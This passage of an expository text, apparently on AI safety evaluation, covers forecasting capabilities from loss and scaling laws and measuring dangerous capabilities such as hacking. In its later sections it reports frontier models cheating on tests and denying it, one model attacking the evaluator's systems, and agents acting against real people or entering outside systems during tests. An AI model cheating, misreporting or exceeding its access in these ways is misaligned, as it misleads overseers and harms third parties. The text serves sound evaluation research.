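A developer can learn a model's loss before spending months on post-training. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. An unusually low loss is a reason to prepare harder tests and to cover abilities that earlier models didn't have. It is also a reason to check whether monitors that read a model's written reasoning still detect dangerous behavior, because models with lower losses seem to do more without written reasoning.

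Loss is much less informative about a particular danger. OpenAI's figures come from code, so they are more relevant to hacking than to biological weapons. A developer could measure loss on laboratory protocols too, but an average can hide a rare skill. In the earlier example, learning a skill that matters for one token in 100,000 lowered the average loss by 0.000045. The difference in loss between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's unreleased model is more than 600 times as large.

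An unchanged loss is weak evidence that a model has gained no dangerous capabilities. If OpenAI had tested GPT-4o for such capabilities and then used loss to decide when to test again, it would have had no reason to test o3. Developers therefore need to repeat their tests after major rounds of reinforcement learning, even if the base model is the same.

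## Forecasting a capability before the model is trained

A developer can measure a large model's loss only after paying for much of the training. An earlier forecast would leave more time to build tests and safeguards, or to decide against the training run. Forecasters have to extrapolate from smaller or older models, often in two steps.

### From computation to loss, and from loss to score

The forecaster first trains a series of small models and fits a scaling law to predict the large model's loss. The forecaster then plots the small models' benchmark scores against their losses, fits a second curve, and reads off the score at the predicted loss. Some forecasters use the loss on general text, while others use the loss on the benchmark's correct answers, as Krajewski and colleagues say Meta did for its Llama 3 models.

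The second curve is often S-shaped:

score = 1/(1 + e^(k(L − M)))

Here L is the loss, M is the loss at which a model scores 50 percent, and k is the steepness of the curve. If k is high, a small error in the predicted loss causes a large error in the predicted score. The table shows the score a forecaster would predict for a model that actually scores 50 percent if the predicted loss were too low by 0.018 or 0.149 nats. These are the average errors of two of the Delphi forecasts.

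| Steepness k | Forecast with a loss error of 0.018 | Forecast with a loss error of 0.149 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 68% |
| 20 | 59% | 95% |
| 50 | 71% | 99.9% |

The same errors change the forecast less where the curve is flat. If k is 20 and the model's loss is 0.3 nats above M, the model scores about 0.25 percent, and an error of 0.018 nats changes the forecast by only 0.1 percentage points. But if all the small models are on the flat part, their scores give almost no information about M, so the forecaster can't tell whether the steep part starts with the next model or much later.

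### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early attempt to forecast a leading model's loss. OpenAI fitted a scaling law to models trained by the same method as GPT-4 with at most 1/10,000 of its computation. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results from that run. The prediction was very close to GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code. OpenAI did not state the size of the error and gave computation only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so outsiders could not repeat the fit.

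OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, the benchmark of short programs. It used models with at most 1/1,000 of the computation and skipped the loss entirely:

average of −ln(pass rate) = α·C^(−β)

C is the training computation, and α and β are positive constants. If small models typically solve a problem 13.5 percent of the time, the left side is 2. If β is 0.1, a thousandfold increase in computation halves the left side to 1, so the typical pass rate rises to 37 percent.

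OpenAI registered these predictions before training finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report plots the third-easiest group, for which the forecast was very accurate. Four of the other five forecasts were almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

A thousandfold extrapolation is impressive, but the formula works only for problems that every small model solves at least occasionally. OpenAI could not estimate the pass rate on problems that small models never solved, which is where a new ability would appear. The forecast therefore shows that developers can predict how an existing ability will improve, which is easier than predicting when a new one will appear.

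The same report includes a trend that reversed. In a task called hindsight neglect, a model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. For example, a bet with a 90 percent chance of losing $100 and a 10 percent chance of winning $50 loses $85 on average, so taking it was a mistake even if the person won. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the worked examples in the prompt are correct but misleading. Every good bet in them won and every bad bet lost, so a model can learn to look only at the outcome. The test question then describes a good bet that lost or a bad bet that won.

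Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on a task called Hindsight Neglect, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier results would have predicted that GPT-4 would fail. OpenAI cited this result as evidence that some capabilities remain hard to predict. It said it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped other developers would do the same.

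### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

HumanEval has an advantage for forecasters because the model writes its own answer. Many other benchmarks offer a list of options. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks to find out where the link between computation and score breaks down. They followed each question through four steps of scoring:

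1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write.
2. Convert the logarithm back into a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the correct option's share.
4. Mark the question as right if the correct option has the largest share.

For each question, the researchers calculated how strongly the result of each step correlated with training computation. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions at step 1, but for only about 40 percent after step 3. Marking the answers right or wrong in step 4 weakened the correlation further, and using the Brier score instead did not restore it.

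Forecasts start to become less reliable at step 3 because that step brings in the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2 percent and the most probable wrong option 1 percent. A larger model gives them 10 and 15 percent. The probability of the correct option has risen fivefold, as a scaling law might have predicted, but the larger model gets the question wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probability of wrong options usually rises with computation, along with that of the correct one.

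Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem. If probability moves from one wrong option to another, the model's answer may change on a question where the options are close in probability and stay the same on another. A forecaster would have to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. Those probabilities varied by several orders of magnitude, even among questions where models gave the correct answer the same probability. The researchers think such predictions might be possible but did not try to make them.

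### Predicting scores directly from computation

Since every step adds error, a forecaster might do better with one step. Krajewski and colleagues, whose formula for predicting accuracy from computation appeared briefly above, fitted

−ln(Q) = A/C^α

where Q is the accuracy on a benchmark, and A and α are positive constants. For multiple-choice tests they first rescaled the accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. If Q is 20 percent and α is 0.2, ten times the computation reduces −ln(Q) from 1.61 to 1.02, which raises Q to 36 percent.

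The researchers, who worked at Apple, did 130 training runs with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. Across twelve benchmarks, the average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on the word problems of GSM8K. In a comparison on the same data, the direct formula was off by 1.5 points on average, while two versions of the two-step method were off by 4.4 and 4.7. The two-step curves often fitted the small models well but extrapolated badly, which the researchers attribute to errors compounding from one step to the next.

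Like OpenAI's formula, the direct formula can't predict when a model will first rise above chance. Krajewski and colleagues fitted it only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The forecasts also apply only to one mixture of training data. When the researchers trained on ordinary web text without added code and mathematics, their models stayed at chance on the coding and math benchmarks at every size.

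### Using models that already exist

Few researchers can afford 130 training runs. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead used 77 published models from 21 families. These models differ in data and design, so the same amount of computation gives different results in different families. To compare the models, the researchers collected each one's scores on eight standard benchmarks and looked for a few underlying quantities that could account for most of the differences in scores.

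Three were enough to explain about 97 percent of the variation, and the first, a kind of general ability, explained nearly 80 percent alone. Within each family, general ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of computation. The researchers then predicted the score on a new task from the three quantities:

ln(score/(1 − score)) = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + v

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's values for the three quantities, and the fit determines the weights w and the constant v. The curve for the new task is therefore S-shaped, but it uses ability in place of loss.

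Ruan and colleagues tested this on four tasks that Wei, Tay and colleagues had listed as emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. For the language tasks, they fitted the curve to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. For arithmetic, they lowered the limit to a quarter of that because too many of the smaller models were already nearly perfect. With so many models, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth curves. The predictions were much more accurate than those based on training compute alone, and the researchers could often predict where scores would rise using models that scored only slightly above chance. They also published their formulas in May 2024, and the predictions held up well when they checked them four months later against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

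They also predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent from the results of weaker models. But GPT-4 already existed, and the method used its scores on ordinary benchmarks. For a model that has not been trained yet, a forecaster would first have to predict those scores from the amount of training computation, which adds another source of error. The method can still help a developer that has just finished training a model decide which expensive tests to run first.

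Post-training complicates all these forecasts because developers keep getting better at it. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the score a good developer could reach with a given amount of pretraining computation. They used results from about 7,000 models to fit a curve that 98 percent of models should score below, then checked whether this held for models released in the following months.

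The curve was accurate to within 2 percentage points on four of the six benchmarks. On difficult mathematics, newer models scored above it too often, because post-training had improved. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best developers could reach about 54 percent on those math problems with a base model trained using 10²⁴ FLOPs, but this estimate will become too low as methods improve. Base models were already close to the curve on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, and far below it on mathematics. A forecast made from base models is therefore most likely to be too low for abilities that depend on reasoning.

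### Fine-tuning small models to reveal a coming ability

The methods so far need at least a few models that have begun to succeed. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to forecast an ability when all the available models still scored near chance. They fine-tuned these models, which means training them a little further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models rise above chance at a higher loss than models that see only a few examples in the prompt, and more fine-tuning data moves the threshold further. The researchers measured the threshold for various amounts of data and extrapolated back to almost none:

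E(D) = k·(ln D)^α + c

E(D) is the loss at which the ability appears after fine-tuning on D examples, and k, α and c are fitted constants. Setting D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt predicts the loss at which the ability appears without fine-tuning.

They fitted the formula to partly trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model called OpenLLaMA, then checked it against versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the real one. They also repeated the forecasts with weaker models to see how early they could have made them:

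| Benchmark | Extra computation between the models used and the first to show the ability |
|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K, word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA, judging grammar | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

An error of 0.1 nats is large. On the OpenEuroLLM curve, lowering the loss by that much, from 1.89 to 1.79, takes about four times the computation. Some of the forecasts were much closer than 0.1, but the error in one that only just met this standard could be as large as the advance warning it was meant to give.

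Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a set of hard programming problems. Even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model solved only 0.16 percent of them. They predicted that the ability to solve these problems would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this because Meta did not train a Llama 2 model of that size.

The researchers suggest using the method for dangerous capabilities but did not test it on any. A developer would need hundreds of examples of the dangerous task, and producing them could be hazardous. The researchers also warn that fine-tuning may help less with agent tasks, which require a model to combine many skills. A complete cyberattack is one such task.

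### Watching a model read an expert's solution

A model that can't solve a problem may still follow someone else's solution. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave models complete solutions and recorded how well the models predicted each next token. The researchers calculated 80 measures, such as how often the solution's next token was among the model's top five predictions. Some measures gave more weight to rare words or to places where the model was uncertain.

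They tested forecasts on OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published copies saved throughout its training. Using copies from the first 80,000 training steps, they predicted the model's final scores on ten multiple-choice benchmarks after 1.4 million steps. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts based on loss and 5.5 for forecasts based on computation.

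The errors behind this average vary widely by benchmark, and the new method was the most accurate on only five of the ten. On ARC Easy it was off by 4.9 points, while the loss forecast was off by 0.1, which contradicts Patel and colleagues' description of their method as comparable to the others even where it is less accurate. The forecasts also covered only one model as it trained for longer, so they don't show that the method can use small models to predict how large ones will perform. On harder problems, such as competition mathematics, the researchers extrapolated only the measures, not the scores.

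The idea could still be useful for dangerous tasks, because the model only has to read a solution, which is much safer and cheaper than carrying one out. The van Adrichem team's hinting method relies on a similar observation, but it requires the model to finish the solution itself.

Researchers can also look for early signs inside the network. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) predicts when induction heads will form in a language model by watching for a component that forms earlier. Across models that differed only in their random seed, the formation times of this precursor and the induction heads had a correlation of 0.977. The median warning was 975 training steps. A simple rule based on the loss predicted the timing equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. The study also included models that could not develop the ability, to measure how often the method raised a false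 alarm. The method gives only a short-range forecast during training, and it requires a known precursor, which nobody has identified for hacking.

### How often forecasts fail

Most of the results above come from researchers presenting a method that worked. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39 percent, improved predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, fluctuated too much to predict, showed no trend, or rose suddenly.

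Lourie and colleagues also found that reasonable choices by the researcher could change the conclusion. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve faster than models trained on another. When they measured the loss on program code instead of web text, the order reversed. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which used a different number of answer options and differed slightly in other settings.

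The 39 percent figure is a reason to check a smooth curve before trusting it, but it doesn't mean that 61 percent of abilities are unpredictable. A task counted as regular only if its scores closely fit one simple formula, so a task whose scores followed a clean S-shaped curve would have counted as irregular, even though a forecaster with enough models might predict it well. Some tasks may also have looked irregular because the data were poor. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group of models showed no trend because their losses were too similar, while a group with a wider range of losses did show one.

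Krajewski and colleagues got better results partly because they used one training method and one data mixture at a time and ignored scores near chance. A developer can control its own small runs in the same way, but an outsider comparing models from different companies can't.

Two of the same researchers returned to the subject in *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether small experiments can replace large ones. They concluded that many scaling laws from tiny models fail because researchers choose poor training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the network. They trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the fitted law on one with 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 combinations, one was clear but imprecise, and with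 256 it was accurate. Larger models were easier to tune, as about 8 percent of random settings came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28 percent at 134 million.

This improves the loss forecast, but only over a limited range. Several laws, each fitted to a separate sample of 128 runs, agreed near the data and then diverged because their estimates of the floor L0 differed. The study recommends trusting a small-scale law for about one order of magnitude and being careful beyond that.

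Lourie and colleagues are less optimistic about predicting scores. As long as the training data stay the same, a developer can use loss to choose the better of two designs without knowing what either will be able to do. Once the data change, loss is no longer a reliable guide, and Lourie and colleagues say that small experiments then have limited power to predict what a large model will do. Developers change their data all the time, and adding more code or biology papers is an obvious way to change a dangerous capability.

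### Forecasts of dangerous capabilities

Among these studies, only *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) forecasts performance on tests of dangerous capabilities. It covers Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and RE-Bench, which measures the ability to do AI research engineering. It also covers SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software.

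They first compared six methods on 38 older models and six ordinary benchmarks. They fitted each method to the earlier models and used it to predict the scores of the best later ones. Some methods predicted the score directly from release date or computation. Others first predicted a measure of general ability, then used that to predict the score. The measure was either the main quantity behind a model's benchmark scores, as in the work of Ruan and colleagues, or its Elo rating, which is based on users' choices between two models' answers. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

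| Forecast from | Straight to the score | Through general ability | Through Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 | 8.2 | 9.5 |
| Training computation | 11.9 | 10.5 | 19.7 |

Here an intermediate step usually helped, whereas Krajewski and colleagues found that it hurt. The difference probably comes from the data. Krajewski's team compared its own models, all trained in the same way, so their relative strength could be predicted almost entirely from computation. Computation is a much weaker guide when the models come from many companies, and a measure of general ability can make up for this. Even so, the combination of computation and Elo rating was the worst of the six.

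Pimpale and colleagues chose release date and Elo rating for their real forecasts because both were public for nearly all leading models. They predicted the following results for January 2026:

| Test | With a simple setup | With the best public setup |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast |

On RE-Bench, an expert's reference solution scores 1. The two columns differ in elicitation, the effort put into getting the model to perform well. With the researchers' simple tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified, while the best public system built on the same model solved 62 percent. That gap is three times the forecasting method's typical error, so a forecast is of little use unless it specifies how much effort testers will put into elicitation.

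The error of 9.5 points was measured on ordinary benchmarks and may not apply to hacking. A forecast based on dates is also limited for safety purposes, because it estimates when the best public models will reach a score if progress continues at the same pace, and a developer can't learn from it whether its own next model will reach that score. The researchers also warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out the effect of letting models compute for longer before answering.

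Other work also suggests that forecasts are likely to be too low when training methods change. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) predicts the abilities of newer models by comparing pairs of transcripts from benchmarks that have become too easy. The method usually worked six months ahead, but it underestimated the mathematical ability of the reasoning models of early 2025. Zhang and colleagues' curve for mathematics was too low for a similar reason. Developers should therefore expect forecasts from older models to be least reliable, and probably too reassuring, just after a new training method arrives.

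The table compares how far each method extrapolated and what it predicted.

| Study | Distance of the forecast | Tested on dangerous capabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,000 times the computation | No, only short programs |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Up to 6.7 times the computation | No, twelve ordinary benchmarks |
| Ruan and colleagues | From weaker to stronger existing models | No, but it included general agent tasks |
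| Snell and colleagues | 1.9 to 4.3 times the computation | No, only proposed |
| Patel and colleagues | 18 times as much training of one model | No, ten multiple-choice benchmarks |
| Pimpale and colleagues | About a year | Yes, hacking and AI research |

None of these studies forecast a model's ability to help with biological weapons. They also did not cover the separate problem of predicting how often a finished model will do something rare and harmful across many queries.

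Hacking would be the easiest dangerous capability to start forecasting, because a computer can check whether an exercise succeeded. A developer could give its small models hints, fine-tune them on harmless exercises, or let them try thousands of times, and then register a forecast before training the large model. A similar forecast for biology would need experts to grade each attempt, and a small model's partial success at planning an experiment may be weak evidence of whether a larger model could guide a person through it.

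## How to measure a dangerous capability

A developer can use a forecast to estimate when a dangerous capability will appear, but someone still has to test the finished model. To design a test, evaluators work out how a model could contribute to serious harm and turn part of that process into tasks. They then try to get the model to perform as well as it can on these tasks, score the results, and decide what the score implies about the real world.

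### Choosing a threat

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 leading systems in areas including cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Areas like these are too broad to test directly, so evaluators need a threat scenario that specifies who the attacker is, what they want to do, and what tools, how much time and how many attempts they have.

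If the attacker is a novice who wants to break into a small company's network, evaluators should test whether the model can do nearly all the work alone. If the attackers are professional hackers, it is more useful to know how much time the model saves them. To measure that, evaluators would have to compare teams with and without the model, as RAND did for biological attacks.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) calls it standard to run cybersecurity tests without the safeguards used on released models. A model that refuses 95 of 100 hacking requests can score at most 5 percent, even if it could carry out all 100 attacks. Its score would mostly measure refusals, which wouldn't help against an attacker who had stolen the model or bypassed its safeguards. Developers can test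 the safeguards separately.

### Building the tasks

METR's tests of autonomous work are a good example because METR describes its methods in unusual detail. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these are mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check.

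To measure a task's difficulty, METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience to do it, and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. This is expensive for long tasks. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks it rated at eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

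Tasks that a computer can check leave out much of what people do at work. In November 2026, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Automating AI research probably requires some judgment of this kind, so a test made only of checkable tasks could make a model look closer to automating that research than it is.

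### Getting the model's best performance

Before METR scores a model, its staff try the model on a small set of development tasks. They choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and returns the results of its actions, and fix problems that cause needless failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set. They keep the two sets separate because adjusting the scaffold on the scored tasks could make the score too high. They also check whether the model had enough tokens to finish. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

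The software used to run an evaluation can affect the results, even when evaluators are careful. METR switched from a system called Vivaria to AISI's system, Inspect, and tested five models on the same tasks in both. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly worse in Inspect, and the other three showed no significant difference. The length of task that o3 could complete half the time fell from 94 minutes to 78.

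Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial training. To compare them, they estimated the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = C′/C

The gain from a technique is the training computation that would have been needed to reach the same score without it, divided by the computation used to train the model. For example, researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It did better than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training computation, so the gain was more than 20.

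| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 | None | 10 times |
| An agent that plans and learns from its mistakes | Over 10 | None | About 80 times |
| Picking the best of 100 solutions with a trained checker | Over 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |

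These figures come from different benchmarks, so they don't show which technique is best, and multiplying them doesn't give a valid combined gain. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains are also often narrow. For example, a calculator helps a model with arithmetic but not with planning.

The low costs matter more for safety. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million. At 0.1 percent of that, fine-tuning would cost $50,000, which many more people could afford. Someone could therefore give a model a dangerous capability after its developer had tested it. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers leave a safety buffer by introducing protections before a model reaches the level they consider hazardous.

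Kaplan's 2026 figures for GPT-4o and o3 confirm that post-training and longer reasoning can add a great deal to a model's capabilities. But OpenAI did that training itself, so the figures don't show that outsiders could have achieved the same result cheaply.

Realistic tools can also make a test dangerous. AISI gave agents internet access during a cybersecurity test because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents took action against real people, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and resumed most of its testing in the fall, with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. Anthropic found four incidents in which its models got into other organizations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access,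 but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Evaluators could avoid such incidents by cutting off the internet completely, but they might then underestimate what an attacker could do with the same model.

### Giving credit for milestones

Milestones make up for the main weakness of exact-match scoring by recording how far an agent got before it failed. Phuong and colleagues used them in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), and several newer benchmarks also use them.

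*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) applies the idea to capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent breaks into a deliberately vulnerable computer. The researchers divided a published solution to each challenge into a sequence of checkpoints, such as finding a password or getting control of a user account. An evaluator reads the record of each run and marks every checkpoint as passed or failed. The score is the number of checkpoints passed.

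An invented example shows how this can give early warning. The table gives each model's chance of reaching a milestone after reaching the previous one.

| Milestone | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a vulnerable service | 95% | 98% |
| Recover a password | 70% | 85% |
| Upload a malicious file | 50% | 75% |
| Get access to the computer | 30% | 60% |
| Gain full control | 5% | 30% |
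| **Complete attack** | **0.5%** | **11%** |

The chance of a complete attack is the product of the five percentages. If the evaluators run the older model 20 times, they have a 90 percent chance of seeing no complete attacks. But in about two of those runs, the model will get access to the computer. On average it will pass 2.1 milestones per run, compared with 2.9 for the newer model. The evaluators can see that the older model is already good at the early stages and that gaining full control is its main obstacle.

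Multiplying these percentages is valid even if the stages aren't independent, because each percentage applies only to runs that reached the previous milestone. Few runs reach the last stage, but evaluators can get more data on it by completing the first four stages themselves and starting the agent at the fifth. In 20 attempts from there, the older model would succeed about once. This approximates the success rate in full runs, since an agent that has broken in by itself has learned things about the computer that a newly started one has not. Evaluators should also calculate the product for each task before averaging across tasks, since easy and hard tasks can have very different obstacles.

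Milestones work best when there is only one route to the goal, as in the challenges that *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* uses. On a real network, an agent might skip several milestones by finding a different way in, and its partial score would be too low. Using published solutions is also a problem, because a model may have read them in training.

*SecRespond* (2026) uses 280 checkpoints to test how well agents clean up after an attack. It gives separate credit for discovering what the attacker did and for planning how to fix it. A plan can earn up to two points, depending on whether the proposed step is correct and whether it would fix the problem completely. The paper also groups checkpoints by skill and divides the points earned by the maximum, which makes scores for the same skill comparable across different simulated networks. Evaluators testing a model's ability to carry out attacks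 could use the same method to find its weakest skill and track that skill in later models.

An agent may also earn partial credit without making real progress. *PartHackBench* (2026) tests scoring methods for this weakness by comparing attempts with the same verified progress on every part of a task and finding the one that a method scores highest. If attempts with equal progress get different scores, the method is rewarding something else, such as a confident description of the work. This is a particular risk when another language model does the scoring.

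### Checking for cheating

Some models cheat on automatically scored tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that all five leading models in an AISI study cheated on cybersecurity tasks. Most did not admit it when asked. AISI found the cases with an automated monitor and considers its counts a lower limit because the monitor may have missed some.

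One of AISI's tasks was impossible because of a configuration mistake. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. Counting this as a normal failure would be misleading, because the model attempted an attack that nobody had asked for, even though it didn't complete the assigned one.

METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating. Several people then review the suspicious runs and correct the scores. Without these checks, cheating can make a model look better at the intended task than it is. But evaluators who simply delete the suspicious runs may lose evidence of other abilities.

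### Why steady progress looks sudden on one task

METR combines its results into a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length means the time a skilled person needs, so an agent with a four-hour horizon may finish such a task in much less than four hours. METR fits this formula to each model's results:

success = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

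Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the expression in parentheses is zero and the model succeeds 50 percent of the time.

The table shows what happens to a four-hour task as the time horizon grows. Each row represents two doublings.

| Time horizon | Success if β = 1 | Success if β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
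| 15 minutes | 2% | 17% |
| 1 hour | 12% | 31% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 88% | 69% |
| 64 hours | 98% | 83% |

With β = 1, the model goes from usually failing the four-hour task to usually succeeding at it as its horizon doubles four times, from 1 to 16 hours. An evaluator who had only this task might think progress had suddenly sped up, although the horizon doubled at a constant rate. With tasks of many lengths, the evaluator could anticipate the change, because when the horizon is 15 minutes, the model almost always fails the four-hour task but succeeds on half of the 15-minute tasks.

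The rise is less sudden if β is smaller. In March 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of a little over an hour. These estimates imply that β was about 0.4. At that value, a rise from 12 to 88 percent would take ten doublings instead of four.

But β describes an average over many tasks, and a model's success rate on a single task can rise faster. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's time horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average success rate on these tasks may rise gradually as models improve, even if they go quickly from always failing to always succeeding on many of the tasks. Success on a dangerous task could rise just as quickly, so the average curve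 isn't a reliable guide to when a model will be able to do it.

### How precise a time horizon is

METR (2026) examined how much its estimates depend on the choice of tasks and method. The table shows the effect on the 50 percent horizon.

| Source of uncertainty | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the test | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| The shape of the fitted curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
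| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower for leading models, with a range of 0 to 60% |
| Leaving out public tasks | Usually a change of 5 to 10%, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |

A model's estimated time horizon can fall when its results improve. METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's data so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, a few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which also raised its predicted success rate on very long tasks. Removing those failures made the curve steeper.

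Confidence intervals for the strongest models are very wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. A model at the bottom of that range could do about half a day's work and one at the top more than a week's, which could call for very different precautions.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis, treating the human times as uncertain. If the human times were all too high or too low by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, but the slope of the trend would stay the same because the error affects all tasks equally. In every version of the analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent.

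ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the hardest tasks to its best professionals, which would make those tasks appear shorter than they are for a typical professional. Because this error would grow with difficulty, it could affect the doubling time as well.

### What zero successes can show

Suppose that a model fails a dangerous task in all of n attempts. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. Evaluators commonly calculate the highest success rate that would still have a 5 percent chance of producing no successes:

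p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large

| Attempts, all failures | Success rate that testers can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

METR's six runs per task are reasonable for fitting one curve to more than 200 tasks. But if a model fails one task six times out of six, its success rate on that task could still be 39 percent. Even after 100 failures in 100 runs, the rate could be about 3 percent, which would give an attacker with 100 independent attempts a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

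Ruling out small risks takes many attempts. To show with the same confidence that an attacker with 100 attempts has less than a 1 percent chance of success, evaluators would need about 30,000 attempts without a success. This is rarely practical for an attack that takes an agent several hours. Evaluators could instead test individual stages, as in the milestone example, and learn from failures with much less testing.

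These calculations account only for bad luck and assume the evaluators' attempts are as good as the attacker's. If all 100 attempts used a poor prompt or lacked a necessary tool, another 900 of the same kind wouldn't make the result much more reassuring.

### Forecasting rare behavior from a small test

A released model may receive billions of queries, and a few of them may be much more likely than average to make it do something harmful. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to use a much smaller test to estimate how bad the worst queries will be.

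For each query in the test, they measure its elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with the harmful behavior. This can be above zero even if the model usually refuses. They then look at how the highest probabilities increase with the number of queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Their formula is equivalent to

−ln Q(n) = A·n^(−γ)

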